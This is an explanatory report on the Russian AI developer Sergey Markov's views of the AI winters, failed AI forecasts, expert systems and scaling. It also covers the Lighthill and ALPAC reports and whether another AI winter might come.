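# Sergey Markov on AI winters, hype cycles and failed predictions about AI

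## Who is Sergey Markov, and what were the AI winters?

Sergey Markov is a Russian AI developer and popular-science writer who directs the development of AI technology at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. His teams there work on GigaChat, a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the image generator Kandinsky, according to *Эпоха разумных систем* ("The Age of Intelligent Systems", 2025), an interview in the Belarusian journal *Наука и инновации*. He also wrote the chess program SmarThink, which won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the championship of the Commonwealth of Independent States in 2005. He founded the popular-science site XX2 VEK ("22nd Century") and wrote a Russian book on AI, *Охота на электроовец* ("Hunting Electric Sheep"). This report's account of his views is based on his lectures and interviews, not the book.

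A subject he keeps returning to is the AI winter: a period of reduced funding for AI research and reduced public interest in it, following disappointed expectations. The usual history has two of them. One runs from about 1974 to 1980. The other starts in 1987, and nobody agrees on when it stopped: Zaykova (Зайкова, 2023), in *Ноябрь искусственного интеллекта* ("November of Artificial Intelligence"), prefers 1993 but notes that others stretch it past 2000. Markov told the story in much this form to a medical audience, in a lecture published as *AI for doctors* (2018). A first "spring" began around 1960, many hopes had collapsed by the late 1970s, and the very phrase "artificial intelligence" went into disrepute. When he trained in computing himself, neural networks came up only in an elective course. (By 2025 he was treating the talk of winters and springs with some irony.)

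In the same lecture, Markov distinguished between applied and universal AI. Applied, or weak, AI is built for one specific intellectual task, such as playing chess. Universal AI, often called AGI, would carry out any intellectual task that a human can. Markov said that every AI system in existence in 2018 was applied. Many of the failed predictions about AI came from people who had built applied systems and forecast universal ones.

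### The forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in the same period. By 1965 Simon was forecasting that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, who had helped to found the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will substantially be solved". In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation, so it is better evidence of what the magazine's readers took AI researchers to believe than of what he believed himself.

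IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, 39 years after Simon and Newell predicted a computer champion within ten. The title was not at stake, but few people would reject the result for that reason. The other forecasts were much further out. Simon's twenty years ran out in 1985 and Life's three to eight years in 1978 at the latest, and nobody had a machine remotely like the one described by either date. Deep Blue was not a step towards one either, since it could only play chess.

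Newspapers sometimes made bolder claims than the researchers. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's electronic imitation of nerve cells, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Open University's *From boom to bust* reprints the passage. The machine itself was modest. It had a 400-pixel camera feeding 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs, according to the historian Thomas Haigh in *Between the Booms* (2024).

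An artificial neuron of this sort multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what a single layer of such weights cannot do. In the simplest case, a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. Let its weights be *w*₁ and *w*₂ and its threshold *t*. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* is at least 0. When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the neuron also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. It should output 0 there, so no choice of weights works. Extra layers solve the problem, but researchers at the time had no good way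 to train them, and funding for neural networks became scarce.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first branch of AI to lose its funding. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a machine that translated Russian into English. It handled 49 selected sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and the press wrote about robot brains. The US government, which had many Russian documents to read, funded further work for a decade.

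The sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", which Haigh remembers from his student days and credits to Anthony Oettinger, show why machine translation was difficult. They look alike, but "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun phrase in the second. To see this, a reader has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. A program with a dictionary and a grammar lacks that kind of knowledge, and nobody knew how to supply it in the quantities required.

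In 1964 the government appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists under John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to look into machine translation. In its 1966 report, the committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and recommended basic research on language instead. About $20 million had gone into machine translation by then. Funding fell steeply, and Zaykova writes that the researchers who carried on felt some shame and kept to themselves. She also points out that few authors call this an AI winter, because ALPAC dealt with only one application of AI.

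### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, a public funder of university research, asked James Lighthill for a personal survey of the whole field of AI. (Zaykova, like many others, attributes the request to Parliament.) Lighthill was an eminent applied mathematician with no stake in the subject. The Council published his survey in 1973, together with dissenting views.

Lighthill sorted the research into three categories by its purpose, and gave each a letter:

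- **A, advanced automation.** Machines that take over particular tasks from people: recognising printed characters or speech, translating, retrieving information, proving theorems.
- **C, the study of the central nervous system by computer.** Models that test theories in neurophysiology and psychology.
- **B, the bridge between them.** Chiefly the building of robots that imitate human abilities such as seeing and deciding, in the hope that the work would feed both of the others.

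Lighthill found disappointment everywhere, and in category A he singled out machine translation, citing the American findings of 1966. Zaykova concludes from this that the cuts fell mainly on A. Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with the passage on B that she quotes at the end of her article. In it, Lighthill finds some encouragement in programs written for very narrow subjects, where the programmer has put in long hours and a lot of human expertise. But he calls general-purpose programs meant to imitate human problem-solving over a wide range thoroughly discouraging, and the goal of such a program looks to him as remote as ever. In Markov's terms, Lighthill saw a limited future for applied AI and no prospect yet of universal AI.

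His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by search looks at each action it could take, then at each action that could follow, and so on. If there are *b* options at every step and the program looks *d* steps ahead, there are *b* to the power *d* sequences to check. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million sequences of four moves (two by each side) and more than two trillion sequences of eight. A method that does well on a toy problem with three options and five steps may therefore be useless on a real one, and a faster computer can search only a step or two further ahead.

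John McCarthy, who had given the field its name, answered that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He also objected that the three categories left out AI as he understood it, the study of problem-solving itself, whether or not it served industry or explained the brain. That objection seems fair. His answer on the explosion is weaker, because researchers had known about the difficulty for fifteen years without overcoming it. Pruning reduces the search, but the growth is still exponential. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs, skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. At best it halves the exponent, so that searching eight moves ahead takes about as much work as searching four did before.

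McCarthy, Donald Michie and Richard Gregory debated Lighthill in a 1973 BBC broadcast, but the debate did not affect funding. The British government ended support for AI in most universities. Research continued at only a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, until 1983, when a new national computing programme called Alvey restored large-scale funding. Of the episodes called AI winters, this is the one where funding cuts can be traced most clearly to a document.

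### The American cuts of the 1970s

The path to the funding cuts is harder to trace in the United States. The main funder there was ARPA (later DARPA), the Defense Department's research agency. Through the 1960s it gave millions of dollars to a few leading laboratories and let researchers like Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and Newell spend the money more or less as they liked. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 ended this by requiring the agency to fund research with a direct military purpose. The amendment was not aimed at AI in particular, but laboratories that had been funded for exploratory research now had to promise a product, and by 1974 open-ended money for AI was hard to find.

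From 1971 DARPA funded a five-year programme to build systems that understood continuous speech. The best, HARPY at Carnegie Mellon University, came close to the stated goals, largely because its builders had programmed in knowledge of what a speaker might say. DARPA had wanted a system that could take orders from a pilot, and it regarded the effort as a failure. The roboticist Hans Moravec later blamed his colleagues, who he said had been "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". In his account, they had promised too much in one proposal and felt unable to promise less in the next. He had also heard that some officials wanted to teach some of these researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing.

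Ron Ohlander of DARPA gave a milder account at a 1984 conference panel, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He said that the agency had sacrificed the speech programme to newer interests, while the bulk of its AI work "stayed intact". He had not been there at the time and was repeating what others had told him, so this is hearsay too, and it comes from the agency that made the cuts. Still, the two accounts are compatible if the cuts hit a few very large contracts. Outside the big laboratories, the field was growing. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to figures that Haigh collected.

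### Expert systems

Expert systems, the sort of program Lighthill had spoken well of, brought the money back. An expert system applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, their chief promoter, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

Haigh describes the working method in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist and wrote down candidate rules in the form *if these conditions hold, then do this*. The engineer loaded them into an inference engine, a general program that matches rules against the facts of a case, and ran test cases. When an answer was wrong, the engineer could trace the chain of rules back to the mistake and ask the specialist what to change. The engine could be reused with other rules, so Feigenbaum's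 group removed the medical rules from Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections, and offered the remaining shell, Emycin, for use in any other field.

The showpiece was XCON, first called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers ordered VAX computers to their own specification, and someone had to work out which cabinets, cables and power supplies each order needed and how they all fitted together. The company had tried to write an ordinary program for this and failed. XCON's first release had 480 rules. One rule that the University of Auckland uses in its teaching helps to decide whether a particular disc can go in a cabinet. In simplified form, a rule of that type says:

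> If a disc drive still needs a place, this cabinet has a free space large enough for it, and the cabinet's power supply can carry the extra load, then put the drive in that space.

After applying this rule, the engine records in its working memory that the space is taken. That new fact may satisfy the conditions of another rule, perhaps one about cabling, which the engine applies next. It continues until the order is complete. Computer scientists call this forward chaining. Each rule is very simple, and the system is valuable because it never omits one.

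By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The savings are less certain. Haigh reports that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system together. Middlesex gives $25 million a year, and another common figure is $40 million over six years. The larger annual figure seems to come from DEC, which had good reason to promote the system. Even the lowest figure would have impressed a company board. By 1985, corporations around the world were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI.

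Governments joined in, largely because they feared Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that could reason and converse. DARPA responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to deliver military applications such as self-driving vehicles. According to Zaykova's figures, the programme had put more than $100 million into 92 projects at 60 institutions within two years.

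### Where the phrase "AI winter" comes from

The first recorded use of the phrase came in the middle of this boom, at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, on the panel in which Ohlander took part. Drew McDermott of Yale University (no recorded relation to John McDermott of XCON, who sat on the same panel) opened by describing a worst case for five years ahead, in which Strategic Computing collapses, the Fifth Generation comes to nothing, every start-up fails, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said this was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", so the phrase was already in circulation, evidently modelled on "nuclear winter". He added that he did not think the scenario very likely.

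The transcript does not support the version in many histories, which Zaykova follows. In that version, Roger Schank of Yale and Marvin Minsky coined the term in 1984 for a chain reaction in which researchers turn pessimistic, the press picks it up, funding collapses and serious research ends. Minsky was not on the panel, and his name comes up only because the journalist Mitchell Waldrop had met him at a seminar that week. Schank was on it, but he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". Schank and Minsky may have said something of the kind elsewhere at the meeting.

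Schank did fear big business. Large firms were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. He thought the groups would disappoint, and that company presidents who had spent millions would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the people at ARPA who understood the research. He also admitted that one of his own forecasts had failed. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do everything he had promised in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he said. He now thought that even fifty years might not be enough.

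Others on the panel were calmer. Ohlander expected a shake-out but thought key successes would outweigh it. John McDermott doubted that disappointment would drive customers away. He thought those who got less than they had hoped for, but still got something useful, would become better informed and stay. An audience member then asked the panel to name expert systems other than XCON that were operating successfully. John McDermott listed several but admitted that he did not know how much those outside DEC were used or what they saved, which was a thin answer for an industry of that size.

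### The collapse

Expert systems were hard to maintain. They did not learn, so every new product or changed procedure required new rules, and each new rule could interact with hundreds of old ones. The programs could also fail absurdly on cases their developers had not foreseen. XCON needed expensive rewriting, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems and their rules. DEC could afford that, but most firms, as Haigh points out, had bought the software to depend less on scarce experts, and now had to hire a new kind of expert to keep it running, at wages the boom had driven up.

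The hardware market collapsed first, for a different reason. AI programmers in America mostly worked in the language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold costly workstations with processors designed to run it fast, perhaps 7,000 in all by 1988. In 1987 ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems, and even some desktop computers, could run Lisp about as well for much less money, and a business worth half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt. Customers could stop buying these machines because of the price alone, without losing faith in AI, so the crash of 1987 is weaker evidence of disillusionment than is usually assumed.

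Zaykova thinks the government's retreat mattered more. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over the DARPA office that paid for computing research, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut the AI budget. At the end of that year the agency abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. It then shifted its computing funds to high-performance numerical machines.

Drew McDermott's worst case had come true nearly on schedule, though Japan did not drop the Fifth Generation at once and some of the speech research went well. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until around 1999. The renaming happened too, as companies in the 1990s kept automating their procedures with hand-written rules but called it "business logic".

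## Does Markov believe the AI winters happened?

Markov accepts that the public lost interest in AI for long periods, but by 2025 he was disputing that research had failed in those years. He states his position most clearly in a lecture published in May 2018 and an interview in *Наука и инновации* in December 2025.

### The 2018 account

In the lecture, Markov said that the first AI spring had failed because there was a large range of tasks that machines could not yet do. He attributed the later revival to faster computers, more data and new models.

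On computers, he pointed to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which multiplies it by about a thousand in twenty years. Graphics cards brought a further gain. The artificial neurons in a layer do not depend on one another, so a graphics card, built to calculate many pixels at once, can also calculate many neurons at once. By 2018 the big hardware makers were competing to design chips solely for this purpose.

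A network also needs examples to learn from, and in the late 1970s very little text existed in electronic form. Markov joked that you could make students type out *War and Peace* for a year to pass their exams and still end up with a very modest sample of the language. IBM's speech researchers had this problem. Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* that their best source of English was 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. The internet and the computerisation of industry ended the shortage. Markov's own employer had been recording about 250,000 telephone conversations a day since 2013, or some 90 million a year.

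Neural networks had stalled around 1969 because nobody had a good way to train several layers, and the new models depended on solving that problem. The method that caught on was backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in *Nature* in 1986. The program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This fails with the old kind of neuron, which outputs either 0 or 1, because a slight change to a weight usually doesn't change the output. Markov mentioned the remedy, which is to replace the step with a smooth curve such as the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). Its slope is σ(*x*)(1 − σ(*x*)), which is never zero, so the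 calculation always gives a direction.

Markov named two types of model, convolutional networks and LSTM networks. Convolutional networks are mainly for images. LSTM networks take in a sequence, such as speech, one item at a time and learn what to keep in memory. He dated both to around the turn of the century, which is about right for LSTM (1997) but too late for convolutional networks. AlexNet, the program with which Hinton and two students won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, combined all three of his causes. It was a deep convolutional network, it ran on graphics cards, and ImageNet supplied more than a million labelled photographs.

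Even this fairly standard account fits badly with the idea of a long period of failure. Two of the three causes came from outside AI, and researchers worked out the third while neural networks were still deeply unfashionable.

### The 2025 account

An interviewer for *Наука и инновации* asked Markov whether inflated expectations might lead to another AI winter. He answered that he regarded the popular notion of winters and springs with some irony, because the periods usually written off as failures were very often times of quite intense research. He gave the 1970s as an example, saying that the decade was a winter only partly, in the sense that society had turned its attention elsewhere.

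In 2018 Markov talked mostly about hopes and reputation, and in 2025 he talked about research. The two accounts are compatible, since a field can be unfashionable and productive at the same time, but they differ on when convolutional networks were invented. In 2018 he placed their invention around 2000, and in 2025 he listed the first of them among the achievements of the 1970s.

### The evidence from the 1970s

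The neocognitron is usually named as the first convolutional network, though Markov does not mention it by name. Kunihiko Fukushima of the Japanese broadcaster NHK published it in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1980. Connecting a single neuron to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image takes 10,000 weights, and what the neuron learns about a shape in one corner doesn't help it recognize that shape in another. Fukushima used small detectors, each covering one patch, and repeated the same detector with the same weights across the whole image. A detector for a 5-by-5 patch needs only 25 weights. The next layer responded if the detector had fired anywhere in a neighbourhood, so small shifts of the image mattered less. Further layers combined simple features into larger shapes.

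Convolutional networks still have this basic layout, but Fukushima did not train his with backpropagation. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs did that in the late 1980s to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 their technology was in commercial cheque-reading machines. So the date Markov gave in 2025 is only just right for the idea, and the date he gave in 2018 is closer to when the idea became useful. The neocognitron was also invented in Japan, so it is weak evidence about a winter that historians mostly locate in Britain and the United States.

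Machines could read characters before the 1970s. According to *This Date in History*, visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York wrote a date on a card, and an IBM system read it and displayed a newspaper headline from that date.

The MINOS programme at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) also dates from the 1960s. *Graphical-Data-Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* (Munson, 1968), SRI's final report to the US Army, records the delivery of MINOS III in November 1968. A television camera scanned the page and a computer isolated one character at a time. An optical device then made 1,024 copies of the character's image and passed them through masks that picked out edges. A learning machine with adjustable weights then assigned the character to a category.

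The SRI team tested the equipment on hand-printed coding sheets, the forms on which programmers wrote out their programs. Recognition improved strikingly when the machine read one person's printing instead of many people's, and improved again when the team combined several classifiers. The researchers also used the rules of the programming language to resolve ambiguous characters. They finished this work before the 1970s began, but Markov describes SRI in the 1970s as building on the success of MINOS, so he may not have meant to date the programme itself to that decade. The 1970s did produce other advances in reading text, such as Ray Kurzweil's reading machine for blind people, launched in 1976, which could handle print in almost any typeface.

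SRI's best-known robot, Shakey, used its sensors to build a model of its surroundings, planned actions within that model and then tried to carry them out. Most of the work was done in the late 1960s, and the project ended in 1972. Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that Peter Hart, one of the project's researchers, moved into expert systems when ARPA's funding for the robot ran out. Of all Markov's examples, Shakey best supports the conventional story.

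The work on speech and dialogue does date from the 1970s. SRI took part in DARPA's speech programme, and in 1977 SRI researcher Barbara Grosz published a study of how a program can follow the focus of a conversation to work out which object a speaker means. But this work did not involve neural networks. Markov also says that much neural-network research has its roots in this period, and the neocognitron is far better evidence for that than anything SRI did after MINOS.

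He could have chosen a stronger example, the work on statistical speech recognition that Fred Jelinek's group at IBM began in the 1970s. The group's program estimated from a large body of text how likely one word is to follow another, and used those probabilities, rather than rules of grammar, to guess which word a speaker had said. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. By about 1992 statistical methods had taken over language processing. Haigh adds that IBM did not regard the project as AI at all, so a historian who counts only work labelled AI would miss one of the decade's most important results.

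### Money, attention and research

An AI winter can be measured in at least three ways: by funding, public attention or research output. Markov's examples concern research. He concedes that AI lost public attention but does not discuss funding, though the funding cuts are the best-documented aspect of the winters.

Haigh goes further than Markov. In his column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM (2023), he argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. Between 1969 and 1978 the ACM grew by less than half, while its AI interest group, SIGART, grew much faster. By 1978 one ACM member in eleven had joined SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in Google's collection of digitised books between 1970 and 1980. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s,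 which most histories treat as a golden age.

If Haigh is right, even Markov's concession about attention may be too generous. But the phrase count includes books from those years that attacked AI. Membership figures measure interest rather than discoveries, and Haigh only suspects that a count of publications would show the same growth. He thinks DARPA's retreat hurt most at a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. He also suspects that the dates 1974 to 1980, which Wikipedia's article *AI winter* was already giving in 2014, owe more to online summaries than to scholarly history.

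Haigh has no such doubts about the winter that began in the late 1980s, which he calls the real one and says lasted two decades. Research grants became harder to get, and by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Yet the subtitle of *Between the Booms* is "After people stopped caring, artificial intelligence got more interesting", which is very close to what Markov said in 2025. In 1988 Judea Pearl published his work on Bayesian networks, which link statements by probabilities and update those probabilities as evidence arrives. Earlier programs had mostly treated statements as either true or false. IBM extended its statistical methods from speech to translation, and by the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could take dictation. Markov could have made his case more easily with the 1990s than with the 1970s.

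Zaykova writes that "AI winter" first referred to a sharp contraction of research and only later came to describe a cycle of investment. The productive decades Markov points to are good evidence against a winter in the first sense but not the second, since good work can continue with less money and attention.

### The AI effect

Markov's definition of AI suggests another reason why the field's history can look like a string of failures. In the 2018 lecture, Markov started from the notion of an intellectual task, meaning one that people traditionally solve with their intelligence. A system that automates such a task is an AI system. He credited this approach to Alan Turing, who distrusted philosophers and wanted to avoid decades of argument about what intelligence is. (Turing's famous paper on machine intelligence appeared in 1950, five years before anyone used the phrase "artificial intelligence",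 so the definition is probably more Markov's than Turing's.)

Taken literally, the definition covers adding and subtracting, since people use their intelligence for that too. A mechanical calculator would then be an AI system. Markov accepted the logic but said that specialists informally leave out trivial tasks, which he called a matter of taste. Calculation would not have counted as trivial two centuries ago, when it was extremely difficult to automate and the first calculating machines were the height of technology. Although a calculator's function hasn't changed, calling it AI sounds odd today.

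This is the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task "intelligence" once a machine can do it. Markov describes the effect here but does not use the term, either here or in the 2025 interview. The best-known formulation comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, whom Haigh quotes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025): "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook defined the field in much the same way, as the study of how to make computers do things at which, for the moment, people are better. By that definition, a problem stops being part of AI once it is solved, so the field always consists of unsolved problems.

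The AI effect explains only part of the disappointment. Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do failed without anyone changing the definition of AI. Work can also regain the AI label. Neural network researchers spent years calling their work machine learning, partly to avoid the stigma of the winter, and Haigh observes that in the 2020s they went back to calling it AI, so their successes then counted as AI.

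### Go

Markov's other example in the lecture was the board game Go, which sceptics liked to cite as something machines played badly and were barely improving at. He said that only ten years earlier, people had seriously argued that existing approaches would never master it, or that success was a very long way off. In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue won at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go.

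There were good reasons for pessimism. A Go position has roughly 250 legal moves, about seven times as many as a chess position, so there are almost four billion sequences of four moves. A chess program can also roughly estimate who is winning by counting the pieces, but Go has no equally simple test.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It still searched through possible moves, but it had learned where to look from human games and from playing against itself. One neural network picked out the few moves worth considering, and another estimated from the position alone which side would win. AlphaGo relied on deep networks, which nobody had made work for Go by 2008, so the sceptics had a point about the approaches of that time. But they were badly wrong about how long it would take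 to find better ones.

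## What does he call hype today, and does he expect another winter?

Markov used Go to show that the sceptics were wrong, but his 2018 lecture also gives two examples of people promising too much: a Swiss project to simulate the brain and IBM's attempt to advise cancer doctors.

### Blue Brain and Watson

Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain project at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, in 2005 to build a working, biologically faithful electronic copy of the human brain. Markov told his audience that the researchers first simulated one 10,000-cell column of a rat's neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and found that signals spread through it as they do in real tissue. In July 2011 they connected 100 columns, or about a million cells. They promised a complete rat brain by 2014 and a human one by 2023.

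By 2018 the rat brain had not appeared. Markov said the team might be behind schedule, or might have succeeded and not want to show anyone. More charitably, he noted that project members had reported in 2015 that signals travel through astrocytes, which are not neurons, as well as through neurons, so some of the earlier work probably needed redoing.

The 2023 date officially still stood, though it was always unlikely to be met. Markov put the human brain at 86 billion neurons, 86,000 times as many as the project had simulated in 2011. Moore's law gives a factor of about 64 in twelve years, so the rest had to come from much bigger machines or much better software. No one had promised that the copy would run at full speed, either. Markov guessed that it would be tens of thousands of times slower than a real brain. At 10,000 times slower, one second of thought would take nearly three hours.

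Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 without having simulated either brain. One of its last big models had 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of a rat's.

Doctors entered a cancer patient's scans, test results and answers to a long questionnaire into IBM's Watson for Oncology, which returned rated treatment plans, each with links to relevant clinical studies. IBM had prepared about 15 million pages of medical text for it, including 25,000 case histories. Markov thought its obvious drawback was that it covered only a few types of cancer. He also relayed others' complaints that it was expensive, had taken a long time, and relied heavily on the views of the particular consultants advising IBM. Expert systems had the same weakness, since a knowledge engineer could write down only what the chosen specialist believed.

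In July 2018, two months after the lecture appeared, the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. IBM later dropped the product, and in 2022 it sold most of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

Neither failure did much harm to AI as a whole. In the 1960s and 1970s the failure of machine translation had helped Lighthill to condemn the entire field, but by 2018 AI had enough successes elsewhere that Watson's failure did not deter investors. Markov stayed optimistic, and told the same audience to expect a fairly big breakthrough in programs that converse with people. The breakthrough came with ChatGPT in 2022, but not for the reason he had expected. He had thought it would come from home devices with chips powerful enough to train a network on their owner's habits, whereas OpenAI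 trained ChatGPT's model in a data centre on an enormous quantity of text.

### A correction without a winter

By December 2025 both the promises and the sums of money were far larger. The interviewer for *Наука и инновации* asked Markov whether stagnation would follow once AI failed to meet every forecast at once. Markov replied that he did not much believe in stagnation, because AI was already part of everyday services. Large numbers of people used chatbots daily, he said, and machine-learning models were behind every internet search, smartphone photograph and voice interface. He thought overvaluation in some areas, followed by a market correction, was quite possible "and even, probably, inevitable", but that it was hardly realistic to expect progress as a whole to stop. Later in the interview he went further and said that a new AI winter was impossible, again because AI had become so much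 a part of life.

Markov sees today's hype partly in the prices investors put on some AI businesses. He also sees it in the exponential curves people like to draw of AI's growth, which he said often make no sense at all.

His forecast closely follows the hype cycle, a pattern in which a technology's reputation rises above its real performance, falls, and then partly recovers. The research firm Gartner, which popularised the idea, calls the high point the "peak of inflated expectations" and the low point the "trough of disillusionment". Zaykova notes that the trough can end with either the collapse of the whole line of research or industry adopting the technology everywhere. Markov expects adoption. He does not say how deep a correction would have to be before he called it a winter, which makes his forecast hard to refute. Private investors now fund most AI research, and they withdraw money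 during a market correction.

Expecting a correction was a fairly safe position by then. Two months before the interview, Goldman's (2025) Fortune report, *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, described companies whose AI projects never got beyond the trial stage and customers who had begun to ask what they were getting for their money. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, welcomed the drop in enthusiasm: "Our thermometer was broken before." Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG thought it was still early spring for AI. Markov's claim that another winter is "impossible" is more distinctive, and he bases it on the everyday use of AI.

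### What everyday use protects

Zaykova writes that expert systems were also in wide use by 1987 and made money for companies, even though the technology was ageing. Their wide use did not save the makers of Lisp machines or the DARPA budget when investment collapsed, but it did protect the technology, and the rules survived as business logic.

Markov's examples have a similar limitation. The model that sharpens a smartphone photograph already exists, costs very little to run, and would keep working even if nobody ever trained a larger one. Such everyday use is a good reason to think that AI will not disappear, but a much weaker reason to think that investors will keep paying for the next generation of models.

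His argument is stronger where AI directly saves money. In the 2018 lecture he described an automated call-centre operator that his team had been developing. It followed a script with 50 or 60 states and cost a quarter as much as a human operator in provincial Russia, who earned about 15,000 roubles a month. A company that saves this much is unlikely to go back to human operators. But DEC also saved money with XCON, and that didn't help the start-ups that had hoped to sell the same idea to other companies.

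The number of users may matter more. Most people never knowingly used an expert system. When a technology is widely used, many more customers would have to lose interest at the same time for another winter to happen.

### Yasnitsky and Zaykova

Russian researchers had been arguing about a new winter for some years before the interview. Leonid Yasnitsky of Perm State University took the pessimistic side at a conference in 2019. His paper *Whether Be New "Winter" of Artificial Intelligence?* (Yasnitsky, 2020) traced the rises and falls in AI's popularity and concluded that a decline in the near future was inevitable. He was extrapolating from a small number of cycles. ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and made AI more popular than ever. Even if "the near future" is stretched to seven years, his forecast has failed, although a decline could still come.

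Zaykova disagreed in 2023. She compares the mood when experts start lowering their expectations to November, and argues that it turns into winter only when something triggers it. In the past the trigger was a report or decision by someone who had the funders' trust or controlled the money, such as Lighthill or Schwartz. She thinks nobody has such power today, because many competing companies pay for AI research, and those that complain of a crisis keep raising their budgets. American employers advertised nearly 800,000 AI-related jobs in 2022. She does not expect a winter in fundamental research, though particular branches, such as computer vision or purely generative models, may have short ones.

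Her argument is stronger than Markov's because it addresses the money rather than the users. Its weakness is that it assumes a winter needs an expert to start it. The market for Lisp machines collapsed without anyone writing a report against them. Competing companies can also lose their funding at the same time if they all depend on the same stock market. Fundamental research might then suffer first, as it did at ARPA in the 1970s.

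Zaykova does see one way another AI winter could happen. In March 2023, more than a thousand researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. If this left a few chosen companies in control of the field, she writes, the competition that protects research would disappear.

### Does adding more still work?

A slowdown in the technology itself could also disappoint investors. For several years developers had improved their models mainly by scaling, or adding computing power, data and parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The interviewer asked Markov whether scaling would stop producing improvements.

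He first answered that you can conclude nothing from a curve of parameter counts alone. However many parameters a model has, it will perform miserably if its developers train it too briefly or on too little data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had demonstrated this in 2022 by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepMind had trained its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. Training each model took roughly the same amount of computing, but Chinchilla performed clearly better.

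Hoffmann's group also fitted a formula to their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. *A*, *B* and the exponents are constants, and the group estimated β at about 0.28. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the last term almost in half, and the next tenfold increase almost halves what is left. Each step costs ten times as much data as the one before and brings about half the gain, but the gain never reaches zero. (Later researchers have disputed the exact constants, though not the general shape.)

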